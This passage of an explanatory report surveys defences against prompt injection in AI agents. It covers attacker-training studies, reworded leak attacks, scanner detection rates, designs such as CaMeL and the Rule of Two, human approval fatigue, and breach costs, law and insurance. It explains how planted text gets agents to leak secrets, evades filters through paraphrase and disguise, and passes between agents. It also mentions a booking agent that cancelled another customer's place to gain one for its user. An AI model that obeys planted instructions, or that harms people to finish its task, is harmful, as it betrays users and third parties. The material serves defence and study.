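| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Hijacked after imitating correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
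| Llama 3.1 8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hijacked after imitating correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. He et al. think this is because both attackers kept reusing a few strategies. Both were rewarded for varying their attacks, but the reward measured differences in wording, so an attacker could earn it by rephrasing the same trick. When the researchers sorted the attacks by how they worked, they found few new kinds in either collection after the early part of the run.

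The evidence that a bigger collection does harm is weak. Only one comparison shows a large gap, and in two of the others the results differ by a single task. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size, so that result is little help in judging the effect of size. On Qwen, where the sizes did differ, the smaller collection did better with one training method and the larger did very slightly better with the other. The study also compares trained models only with each other, so it doesn't show that training on repetitive attacks is worse than no training.

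The case for variety is stronger. PIPETTE earned an extra reward for strategies it hadn't used before. Its collections of attacks were the largest, and they produced the best defence in every comparison. But its attacks also differed in other ways, such as how the researchers sampled them. A language model judged how varied the attacks were, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. Still, the result fits OpenAI's experience with multiple defenders.

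The complete PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check each planned action against the user's request. It kept the attack success rate between 0% and 10% on three models, even when the attacker had about 250 tries per task. One of the three was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had trained with an instruction hierarchy. The stronger of two automated searches hijacked it in 37 of 40 tasks before the extra training and in four afterwards. A model with only four billion parameters generated the attacks, so a more capable attacker might do considerably better.

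### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) kept the attacker's goal the same and changed only how the planted text presented it. They gave an agent a made-up secret, told it to protect the secret, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's tools recorded what it tried to send but sent nothing. They counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading the page with the planted text but not after reading a clean version.

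GPT-4o resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the page presented the same leak as a routine part of the task, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial with the two most effective wordings. Five of the six models tested leaked much more often when the attack was reworded this way. Most of the models are small and all are now old, and each trial allowed only one action, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

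Not every rewording works. The researchers wrote 13 entirely new versions, and none succeeded in 130 trials. But an attacker who had one working method and tried three paraphrases of it would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. A published attack can therefore remain useful after a vendor blocks its original wording.

Filters on outgoing data had a similar weakness. When attacks disguised the secret, a filter that searched the agent's requests for it cut their success rate only from 57% to 50%. Rahman and Kim then extended the filter to undo the disguises they had anticipated, and it stopped every attack that used them. A third of the attacks that used other disguises still succeeded.

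SecAlign training did not prevent leaks either. In an agent, the trained model leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the same model without the training. Identical runs differed by about 13 percentage points, so the higher rate doesn't show that SecAlign made leaks more likely. SecAlign had been set up correctly, since the trained model resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the untrained model always obeyed it. But SecAlign's developers had not trained it for use in agents.

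Meta-SecAlign is meant for agents, and the measured success rate of attacks on it depends heavily on the attacker. An attacker used by He and colleagues hijacked an eight-billion-parameter version in only 12.5% of tasks, but it had managed just 17.5% against the untrained model. *PISmith* (2026) introduces an attacker of the same name and reports that it succeeded on the first attempt in 87% to 99% of cases against a model of the same size, and within ten attempts in every case. The tasks differed, but a buyer who saw only the 12.5%, or the developers' own figure of 2%, would get a very misleading impression of the defence.

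A finished product can also do better than the model behind it. Rahman and Kim tried some of their pages on ChatGPT, using their own account, and it leaked the secret in none of the 48 valid trials. With so few trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7%. They couldn't tell whether the protection came from a newer model, a filter or a different system prompt.

### What a claimed detection rate tells a buyer

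Rahman and Kim asked a small OpenAI model to check pages for instructions to disclose a secret. It flagged all 80 pages with planted instructions and no clean ones. They call this an upper bound because they had told the model exactly what kind of attack to expect. A vendor that tests its scanner on the kind of attack it was built to catch will get similarly inflated results.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor mentions thousands of successful test attacks, a buyer should ask how many were the same attack. As with the rates in system cards, the number of tries and the attackers' freedom to adapt matter more than the number of successful attacks.

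Adding a second scanner may help less than expected. Two scanners that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. But developers train many scanners on similar collections of known injections, so the scanners are likely to miss the same attacks. An attacker can also search for text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues still succeeded against several scanners combined.

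A detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, a million web pages would contain about eight injections. The scanner would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real. Staff would soon ignore the alerts. A company could make the scanner less sensitive, but the scanner would miss more of the attacks that resemble ordinary business text, which are already the hardest to detect.

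If the software discards everything the scanner flags, each false alarm may leave a task unfinished. The number of tasks lost this way varies widely between products. PIGuard roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed in the 2025 tests, but when He and colleagues used it with Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark, the agent completed slightly more tasks than without it (64% against 62%). A vendor's figure for false alarms may therefore not apply to another company's system.

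Filters can disrupt users' work even when they correctly detect an injection. Against one type of attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard cut the success rate from 25% to zero, but the share of users' tasks completed fell from 46% to 20% because the scanner discarded useful data along with the injection. An outsider who can't steal anything may still be able to keep an assistant from reading a document by planting text in it that the scanner is sure to flag.

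A buyer can measure false alarms fairly easily by running the scanner on a few weeks of its own mail and documents before letting it block anything. It is much harder to measure how many attacks a determined person could get past the scanner, because that requires skilled testers with enough time to adapt. Without such a test, a high detection rate is mainly evidence that the scanner catches well-known attacks.

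## Product designs that limit the damage

Filters and training sometimes fail to stop a model from following planted instructions, so a company can also design its product so that a hijacked model can do little harm. David C suggests assuming that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. If that would be unacceptable, the company should limit the tools with ordinary code, which planted text can't override.

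### Matching the model's privileges to the author's

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to search an employee's mailbox or send mail from the employee's account, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

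*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any harmful action. This applies to the agent's answers as well as its tool calls, because an answer can contain a link that leaks data.

Applying the rule strictly would prevent a lot of useful work. A customer service assistant, for example, has to read customers' emails and reply to them. Developers have therefore looked for designs that keep most of the protection but allow more of this work.

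### A mail assistant with one part removed

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three properties, a person must supervise the agent or another reliable check must be in place. The last property includes more than the trifecta's route for sending data out, so the rule also covers deleted files and unwanted payments.

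An assistant that handles a company's email might summarise new messages, search old ones to answer questions, and send replies. An outsider's email could get it to collect confidential messages and forward them. The company can prevent this by removing any one of three abilities: reading email from outsiders, reading confidential messages, or sending messages outside the company.

| Part removed | Change to the product | Attack that ends | Feature lost |
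|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only mail from verified colleagues | Instructions sent directly by an outsider | Help with mail from customers, suppliers and strangers |
| Private data | It sees only the new message, with no access to the mailbox, files or contacts | Theft of other messages | Answers that draw on earlier mail, such as the status of a project |
| Outward route | It saves drafts but can't send mail, open web pages or display outside links and images | Theft without an employee's help | Automatic replies and web searches |

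Each version has gaps. A verified colleague may forward an outsider's message that contains planted text. An assistant that sees only the new message can still leak that message, and if it can send mail, it can write to other people in the employee's name. An assistant with no way to send data out itself can still hide data in a draft that the employee then sends. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such data could be in invisible characters, so even a careful reader might miss it. Ordinary code can strip those characters out.

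Removing a product's ability to send data out usually reduces its usefulness the least. A mail assistant that can't read outsiders' mail or remember earlier messages has lost most of its purpose, while one that only writes drafts for the user to send still saves much of the work. Letting it send mail automatically to colleagues is still unsafe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may want it to email a colleague, for example to ask them to approve a risky request or ignore a security alert.

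Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. For example, the agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outward connections before opening internal systems. Text planted on a web page would still be in the context, but the agent would have no way to send the internal data out.

### How CaMeL keeps data from changing the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a design for agents that need all three parts of the trifecta. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the paper's example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. The assistant has to get Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes, which an attacker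 may have altered.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, finds the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables whose contents the privileged model can't see.
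3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. That model returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. Security engineers call these records capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

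When a user asks an assistant built on CaMeL to email Bob at an address in the user's notes, a privileged model writes the whole plan before a quarantined model reads the notes. Text planted in the notes therefore can't add a step such as forwarding the mailbox, but it can still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 design, which also paired a privileged model with a quarantined one, had this weakness. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where the address came from, so it can require the user to confirm the address before it sends anything.

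Permissions also have to carry over when an agent combines data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a rule for this. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the people who may read a summary of both are

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The software would therefore stop the agent from emailing the summary to Ana, Dev or an outsider, whatever the documents told it to do.

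Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, which worries Willison because even security experts find such rules hard to get right. Each policy also covers only one tool call. The extension in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs, so an unsafe plan fails at the start instead of halfway through. It can enforce, for example, a security team's rule that an agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network.

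### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, says the design "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Results from later tests are mostly consistent on security, but they differ on how many ordinary tasks fail because of the design.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, put the performance loss for designs of this type at up to 30% on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. CaMeL didn't cause all 68 failures, since an unprotected agent would also have failed some of the tasks. The researchers also had to adapt CaMeL's code for the test, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

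Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinating agent, then attacked the system with and without CaMeL. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop averaged 13.4 points, so it may keep shrinking as models improve.

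The drop in attack success is weak evidence about current models, because almost all the successful attacks were on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defence, though an adaptive attacker should gain less against CaMeL than against a scanner, because CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their results measure only the protection from the fixed plan.

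Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to plan before seeing any data. If an email shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its program already includes. This makes CaMeL a poor fit for requests like "do what this email asks". The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, and the researchers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable performance.

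The few attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, one agent read job applicants' details from a database and the coordinating agent summarised them. The third agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, along with text planted in the database. The third agent treated the planted text as part of the user's instructions and also emailed the details to an outside address.

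Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. After the change, no attack succeeded, but the share of industrial tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Citing *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), they also report that CaMeL's interpreter can mark a value as trusted even though it depends on untrusted data. Their version has the same gap, so the code currently gives a weaker guarantee than the design.

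### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They ask what an agent with a limited job can safely do, and describe six design patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
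| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A model with tools directs one without tools, which reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the model without tools produces |
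| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Influence any step taken before the removal |

Map-reduce suits the NCSC's recruitment tool. If a separate model scores each CV and can return only a number, text hidden in one CV can raise that candidate's score but can't affect the other candidates' scores.

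A fixed plan gives less protection when the tools in it are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan allows only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. To prevent this, the plan would have to fix the folders as well as the commands.

### Checking outbound addresses

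Companies have clearly put outbound checks into products. The 2026 studies of CaMeL, by contrast, ran research code on benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. An approved address may forward the request to an attacker's server, which was possible in EchoLeak. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

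Before an agent automatically opens a link, OpenAI checks the complete address against an index of public web addresses. The index comes from a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address already in it is unlikely to contain a user's private data, and the agent can open it. If the address isn't there, the software has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

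A URL with somebody's home address added to the end would normally fail this check, even on a well-known site. The check would also delay some legitimate requests, since new or personalised pages may not be in the index. OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak data through the URL itself, not that the page is accurate or free of planted instructions.

OpenAI applies a related safeguard to pages opened in its Atlas browser and to searches and pages in Deep Research, the product in which Radware found ShadowLeak. When the software detects that an agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation, it blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft* reports that in February 2026 the company introduced a Lockdown Mode, which switches off high-risk agent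 features. This mode could suit staff who handle very sensitive data and can manage without them.

### Credentials, permissions and logs

The three coding agents in Guan's attacks revealed access keys, which an agent can't do if it never holds them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that keeps keys out of the agent's context. The agent names a service, such as GitHub, and software outside the agent's reach adds the key to the request only if the request is going to that service's own address.

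In September 2026 the researchers, who all work for the vault's maker, Corvic AI, ran 16 checks on it. A request to GitHub worked, and they found no key in the agent's settings, files or visible requests, or in requests to other sites. They didn't test redirects or run any injection attacks, so the results show that the basic mechanism works but not how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

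An agent can still use a key it can't read, for example to delete a project. The researchers rate the vault as barely reducing the risk from a connection with too many permissions. They recommend separate accounts for reading and writing, and access tied to each user instead of a shared administrator account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take.

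The services an agent uses should check permissions too. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) describes an Australian gym whose booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. A customer's agent, asked only to book a class, removed the first person on the waiting list so that its own user gained a place. This involved no injection, but an attacker could have used the same gap.

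Logs help a company notice an attack and work out what it reached. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. Failed calls are a less reliable warning when the attacker has practised on a private copy of the product. Full logs also create another store of confidential data, and Kenney and colleagues advise removing credentials from them.

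### How much human approval helps

Many of these designs ask the user to decide when the software can't determine whether an action is safe. The evidence suggests that people make these decisions poorly when the requests are frequent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. According to Unless, which sells AI agents, the testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode's check caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

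The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check would have allowed. In that trial, human review would have added very little to the check. *Unless* argues that Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish such unflattering figures, but Anthropic was using them to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic feature. Even so, the difference between 800 and six is too large to dismiss.

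People did better in a browser game in which players approved or rejected a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player caught about two thirds of the threats. But about a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew it was a test. At work, someone might approve hundreds of harmless requests before seeing a dangerous one. Some players caught every threat, but only by blocking many safe commands, which would make the agent useless at work.

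These results are for coding commands, which can be hard to understand. An employee may more easily notice a strange recipient on an email, at least on a full screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that checking the same email through a voice assistant would be much harder.

Users might pay more attention to approval requests if they saw fewer of them. Kolluri and colleagues argue that tracking where data came from has the overlooked benefit of reducing these requests, because the software needs to ask only when it can't show that an action follows the policy. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a basic version of this approach cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers assumed that users would approve every remaining request on the completed tasks, so the result doesn't show whether people make better decisions when they see fewer requests.

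Kolluri and colleagues also let a user approve a source instead of each action, so the user could approve an email with ten tasks once rather than approve ten separate steps. This saves effort but makes a mistake more harmful, because the approval also covers any hidden text in the email.

Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems, according to Unless. This is sensible because auto mode's check also misses some dangerous commands. Approval is most useful when it is reserved for rare, serious actions and the reviewer can clearly see the details.

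### What a secure design can still get wrong

An agent can give the user false information even when the product's design controls every action it takes. The phishing campaign that Barracuda described tried to exploit this weakness. If an outsider's email gets the mail assistant to report that a supplier's new bank details have been verified, the employee then pays the attacker, even though the assistant has used no forbidden tool.

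CaMeL has the same limit, because planted text can influence the summary that the quarantined model writes. Untrusted data can also affect which planned steps the program takes. If a plan includes paying an invoice once an email confirms approval, a forged confirmation may trigger the payment unless the policy requires better evidence. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

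Software can make a false summary easier to catch by labeling each statement with the message it came from. The software should add these labels itself, since a model that writes its own citations can leave them out, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. But a label doesn't show whether a statement is true, so an employee asked to change a supplier's bank details would still need to call the supplier on a number the company already had.

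## What leaks cost and who bears the loss

A company that connects an assistant to its mail or customer records needs some idea of what a leak would cost and how much of that cost it would bear. Researchers have collected a lot of data on the cost of large breaches, but very little of it concerns assistants and none of it isolates the cost of prompt injection.

### IBM's $5 million average

The most widely quoted figures come from a yearly study for IBM by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 security and business leaders, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*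 (2026) notes that the organisations came from 16 countries and 17 industries, and that the average was the highest in the study's 21 editions. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) attributes the 12% rise over the previous year to higher detection and escalation costs and more lost business.

The organisations' own representatives estimated these costs. An anonymous guide to the 2025 edition, databreachcost.pages.dev (2026), says that the study follows costs for two years to include lawsuits and departing customers. It also says that the sample leans towards larger organisations and that the average excludes breaches of more than a million records, which the study analyses separately. The 2026 edition probably uses much the same method.

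The average cost of a breach varies widely by country. It was about $11.5 million in the United States. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives an average of £3.13 million for the UK, where the figure fell.

The headline of IBM's release gives $6 million as the average cost of an "AI-enabled" breach, meaning one in which the attacker used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. The victim might not have had an assistant at all. IBM's report page gives the same average for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's responses. This leaks data through a model, but the attacker doesn't need to plant any instructions.

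More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's sample reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the connections between programs) and mistakes in cloud settings, at 27% each. The first group could include some prompt injections, but IBM doesn't count them separately. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how likely a company with an assistant is to suffer one.

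Claims Journal also reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Such controls are a good idea, but the figure shows nothing about what causes breaches if about 92% of all companies lack them.

### Why the average can't price one injection

IBM's study includes only breaches that organisations have discovered and whose cost they have estimated. Many leaks through an assistant would be much smaller. Paul's attack on Claude's memory extracted a name, an employer and a home town, and responding to that would cost far less than $5 million. An injection that stole a developer's access keys could cost far more than the average if the attacker used them to reach a customer database.

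Even among similar incidents, the average cost can be far from the typical cost. Suppose 99 leaks cost $10,000 each and one costs $50 million. The average is about $510,000, which is 51 times the typical cost and about 1% of the highest. A company that budgeted $510,000 per leak would nearly always set aside too much, and occasionally far too little.

The average cost per record understates the cost of a small leak, because much of the work of responding costs the same for one record as for a thousand. According to IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026), the average Indian breach cost 255 million rupees and involved 39,500 records, or roughly 6,500 rupees a record. At that rate, a leak of one customer's record would cost less than an hour or two of a specialist's time in many countries. But the company would still have to find out what the assistant had read,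 whether other customers' data had leaked and whom to tell.

The average cost of a breach also doesn't account for how likely a breach is. Most injections fail, and many that succeed steal no data, so the average can't be used as the cost of an injection. A better estimate would start from the data a particular assistant can reach and the actions it can take. The limits on tools and permissions described earlier therefore reduce the likely cost of a leak as well as the chance of one.

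### Who pays

The company that deploys the assistant usually pays first, but it doesn't bear the whole loss.

| Loss | Who bears it first | Who might reimburse it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, legal advice and notification | The deploying company | Its cyber insurer |
| Lost customers and contracts | The deploying company | Often nobody |
| Money sent to a fraudster | The company or person who sent it | A bank or insurer, in some cases |
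| Fraud, distress and time spent replacing passwords | The people whose data leaked | The deploying company, if they can prove a claim |
| Repairs to the product | The vendor | Nobody, though customers may have to do some of the work |

The fourth row matters most for public policy. A person whose medical details are in someone else's mailbox didn't choose the assistant and doesn't benefit from it. If that person can't trace a later fraud to the leak, the company that deployed the assistant will never pay for it. A company that counts only its own likely costs will therefore accept more risk than if it had to pay for everyone's losses.

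A company can't easily escape responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice its website's chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. No outsider had manipulated that chatbot, so the ruling leaves open how a court would divide the loss between a company, its vendor and an attacker who manipulated the assistant.

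### Duties under data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. A company that connects an assistant to its customer records is normally the controller, and the vendor that runs the assistant is normally a processor acting for it. Both must keep the data secure, but the controller has to deal with the regulator and the people affected.

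A personal data breach includes any accidental or unlawful disclosure that results from a failure of security, whether an attacker broke in or an assistant sent the data with valid permissions. A flaw such as EchoLeak isn't a breach in itself if nobody used it to obtain personal data.

Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained*, a security vendor's guide, lists the deadlines for reporting a breach under several sets of rules:

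- GDPR gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.
- NIS2, an EU law on the security of essential and important services, requires a first warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report within a month.
- HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives organisations up to 60 days to tell patients.

Under the GDPR, a company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The guide starts the 72 hours when the company confirms that data has been exfiltrated, which is too narrow because the duty also covers other kinds of disclosure.

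These deadlines are hard to meet without good logs. In a leak like ShadowLeak, the data leaves from the vendor's servers, so the company may first hear of it from the vendor. The company then has three days to find out which messages the assistant read and whose details they contained. If it can't determine that from the logs, it may have to warn everyone whose data the assistant could have reached.

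A company that reports a breach isn't admitting that it violated GDPR, because the regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, not perfect security. Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* interprets this as a duty to protect personal data against prompt injection. GDPR doesn't name any type of attack, but the interpretation is sensible. National security agencies publish warnings about prompt injection, so a company can hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

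In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that a data controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was appropriate. People may also be able to claim compensation for a well-founded fear that somebody will misuse their data. If courts applied this reasoning to an assistant, a company that could show why it had granted each permission and how it had tested the product would have a much stronger case than one that had relied on an instruction in the system prompt.

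Under the GDPR, fines for breaching the security or notification duties can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice as high for violations of the regulation's basic principles, which include confidentiality.

Some harmful leaks involve no personal data. If an assistant reveals a client's merger plans, data protection law may hardly apply, but the client could sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

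In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about privacy or security. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported the subpoenas. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that, according to one person familiar with the matter, the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

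The agency asked for both marketing and incident records, so it could compare what the developers promised with what happened. The subpoenas are a way to gather evidence and don't establish that either company broke the law. A business that tells customers its assistant keeps their data private makes the same type of claim and should be able to support it.

### Contracts and insurance

A company that loses money from a leak may try to recover it from its vendor. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous year and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Under such a cap, a customer that paid $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000, about 1% of the average breach cost that IBM reports. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit for data breaches.

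The customer would also have to show that the vendor had broken the contract. This may be difficult when the vendor has warned of the risk, as Anthropic did for its web fetch tool and Google did for Antigravity. Such warnings help careful customers, but they make it easier for a vendor to argue that the customer accepted the risk. If the assistant combines one company's model with another's mail connector, each supplier can blame the other.

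Insurance may cover part of the loss. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, says a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, while a technology firm's professional liability policy could cover claims over software errors. Insurers now want to state explicitly what they cover, and more often they exclude AI.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any trained model that can create "content or responses" and so would apply to an ordinary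 email assistant.

These exclusions have a limited effect on coverage for data leaks because they apply to general liability policies, and companies mostly rely on cyber policies to pay for breaches. They could still matter if someone sued over the publication of private information, which some general liability policies treat as a personal injury.

Other exclusions go further, including one from the insurer Berkley that is labelled "absolute", according to Jones Day (2026). The law firm adds that cyber or property policies may still cover some business interruption involving AI. A lawyer quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* considers the standard wording an important step towards helping insurers define and price AI risks. Filings for exclusions are increasing, but Insurance Journal (2026) reports that nobody will know how widely insurers use them until policies come up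 for renewal. One expert it quotes expects some version to spread quickly to most types of cover.

A company should also check what triggers its cyber policy. If the policy covers losses from unauthorised access to a computer system, an insurer might argue that an assistant that sent the data using its own valid login had authorised access. Payments to a fraudster may come under a separate section with a lower limit. The company can ask the insurer about both before connecting the assistant, while the design can still change.

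### What companies gain from AI

The costs have to be weighed against the benefits, which are also hard to measure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP.

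Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The share scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Scaling is still limited within any single function, with IT highest at 12% and knowledge management next at 11%. Knowledge management often involves searching internal documents, so an assistant used for it may well have access to confidential data.

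Financial returns haven't grown with adoption. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. McKinsey classed about 6% as high performers, meaning they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Yet 80% of respondents who use AI at work said it had made them more productive.

These results are compatible because time an employee saves on email increases profit only if the company uses it to do more work or cut costs. Some savings are also too small to notice in a whole company's accounts. For example, 38% of respondents whose organisations used AI in service operations reported lower costs there, mostly by 10% or less. Running costs offset some of the gain, and a fifth of respondents said these costs had limited their use of AI.

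These figures are all respondents' own estimates, and executives who approved a project may overstate its results. The survey also covers every type of AI, so it can't show the value of giving an assistant access to confidential mail or letting it send replies without approval. These features create much of the risk, and a company could measure their value by comparing teams that have them with teams that don't.

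High performers were much more likely than others to say they were working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most functions. This suggests that companies can take precautions and still benefit, but with only 92 high performers, the survey doesn't show that precautions raise profits.

### The claim that 73% of deployments are vulnerable

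Articles about the risk often repeat the statistic that prompt injection "appears in over 73%" of the live AI systems that security auditors have examined. Vectra AI credits this finding to OWASP, but no original source for it can be found.

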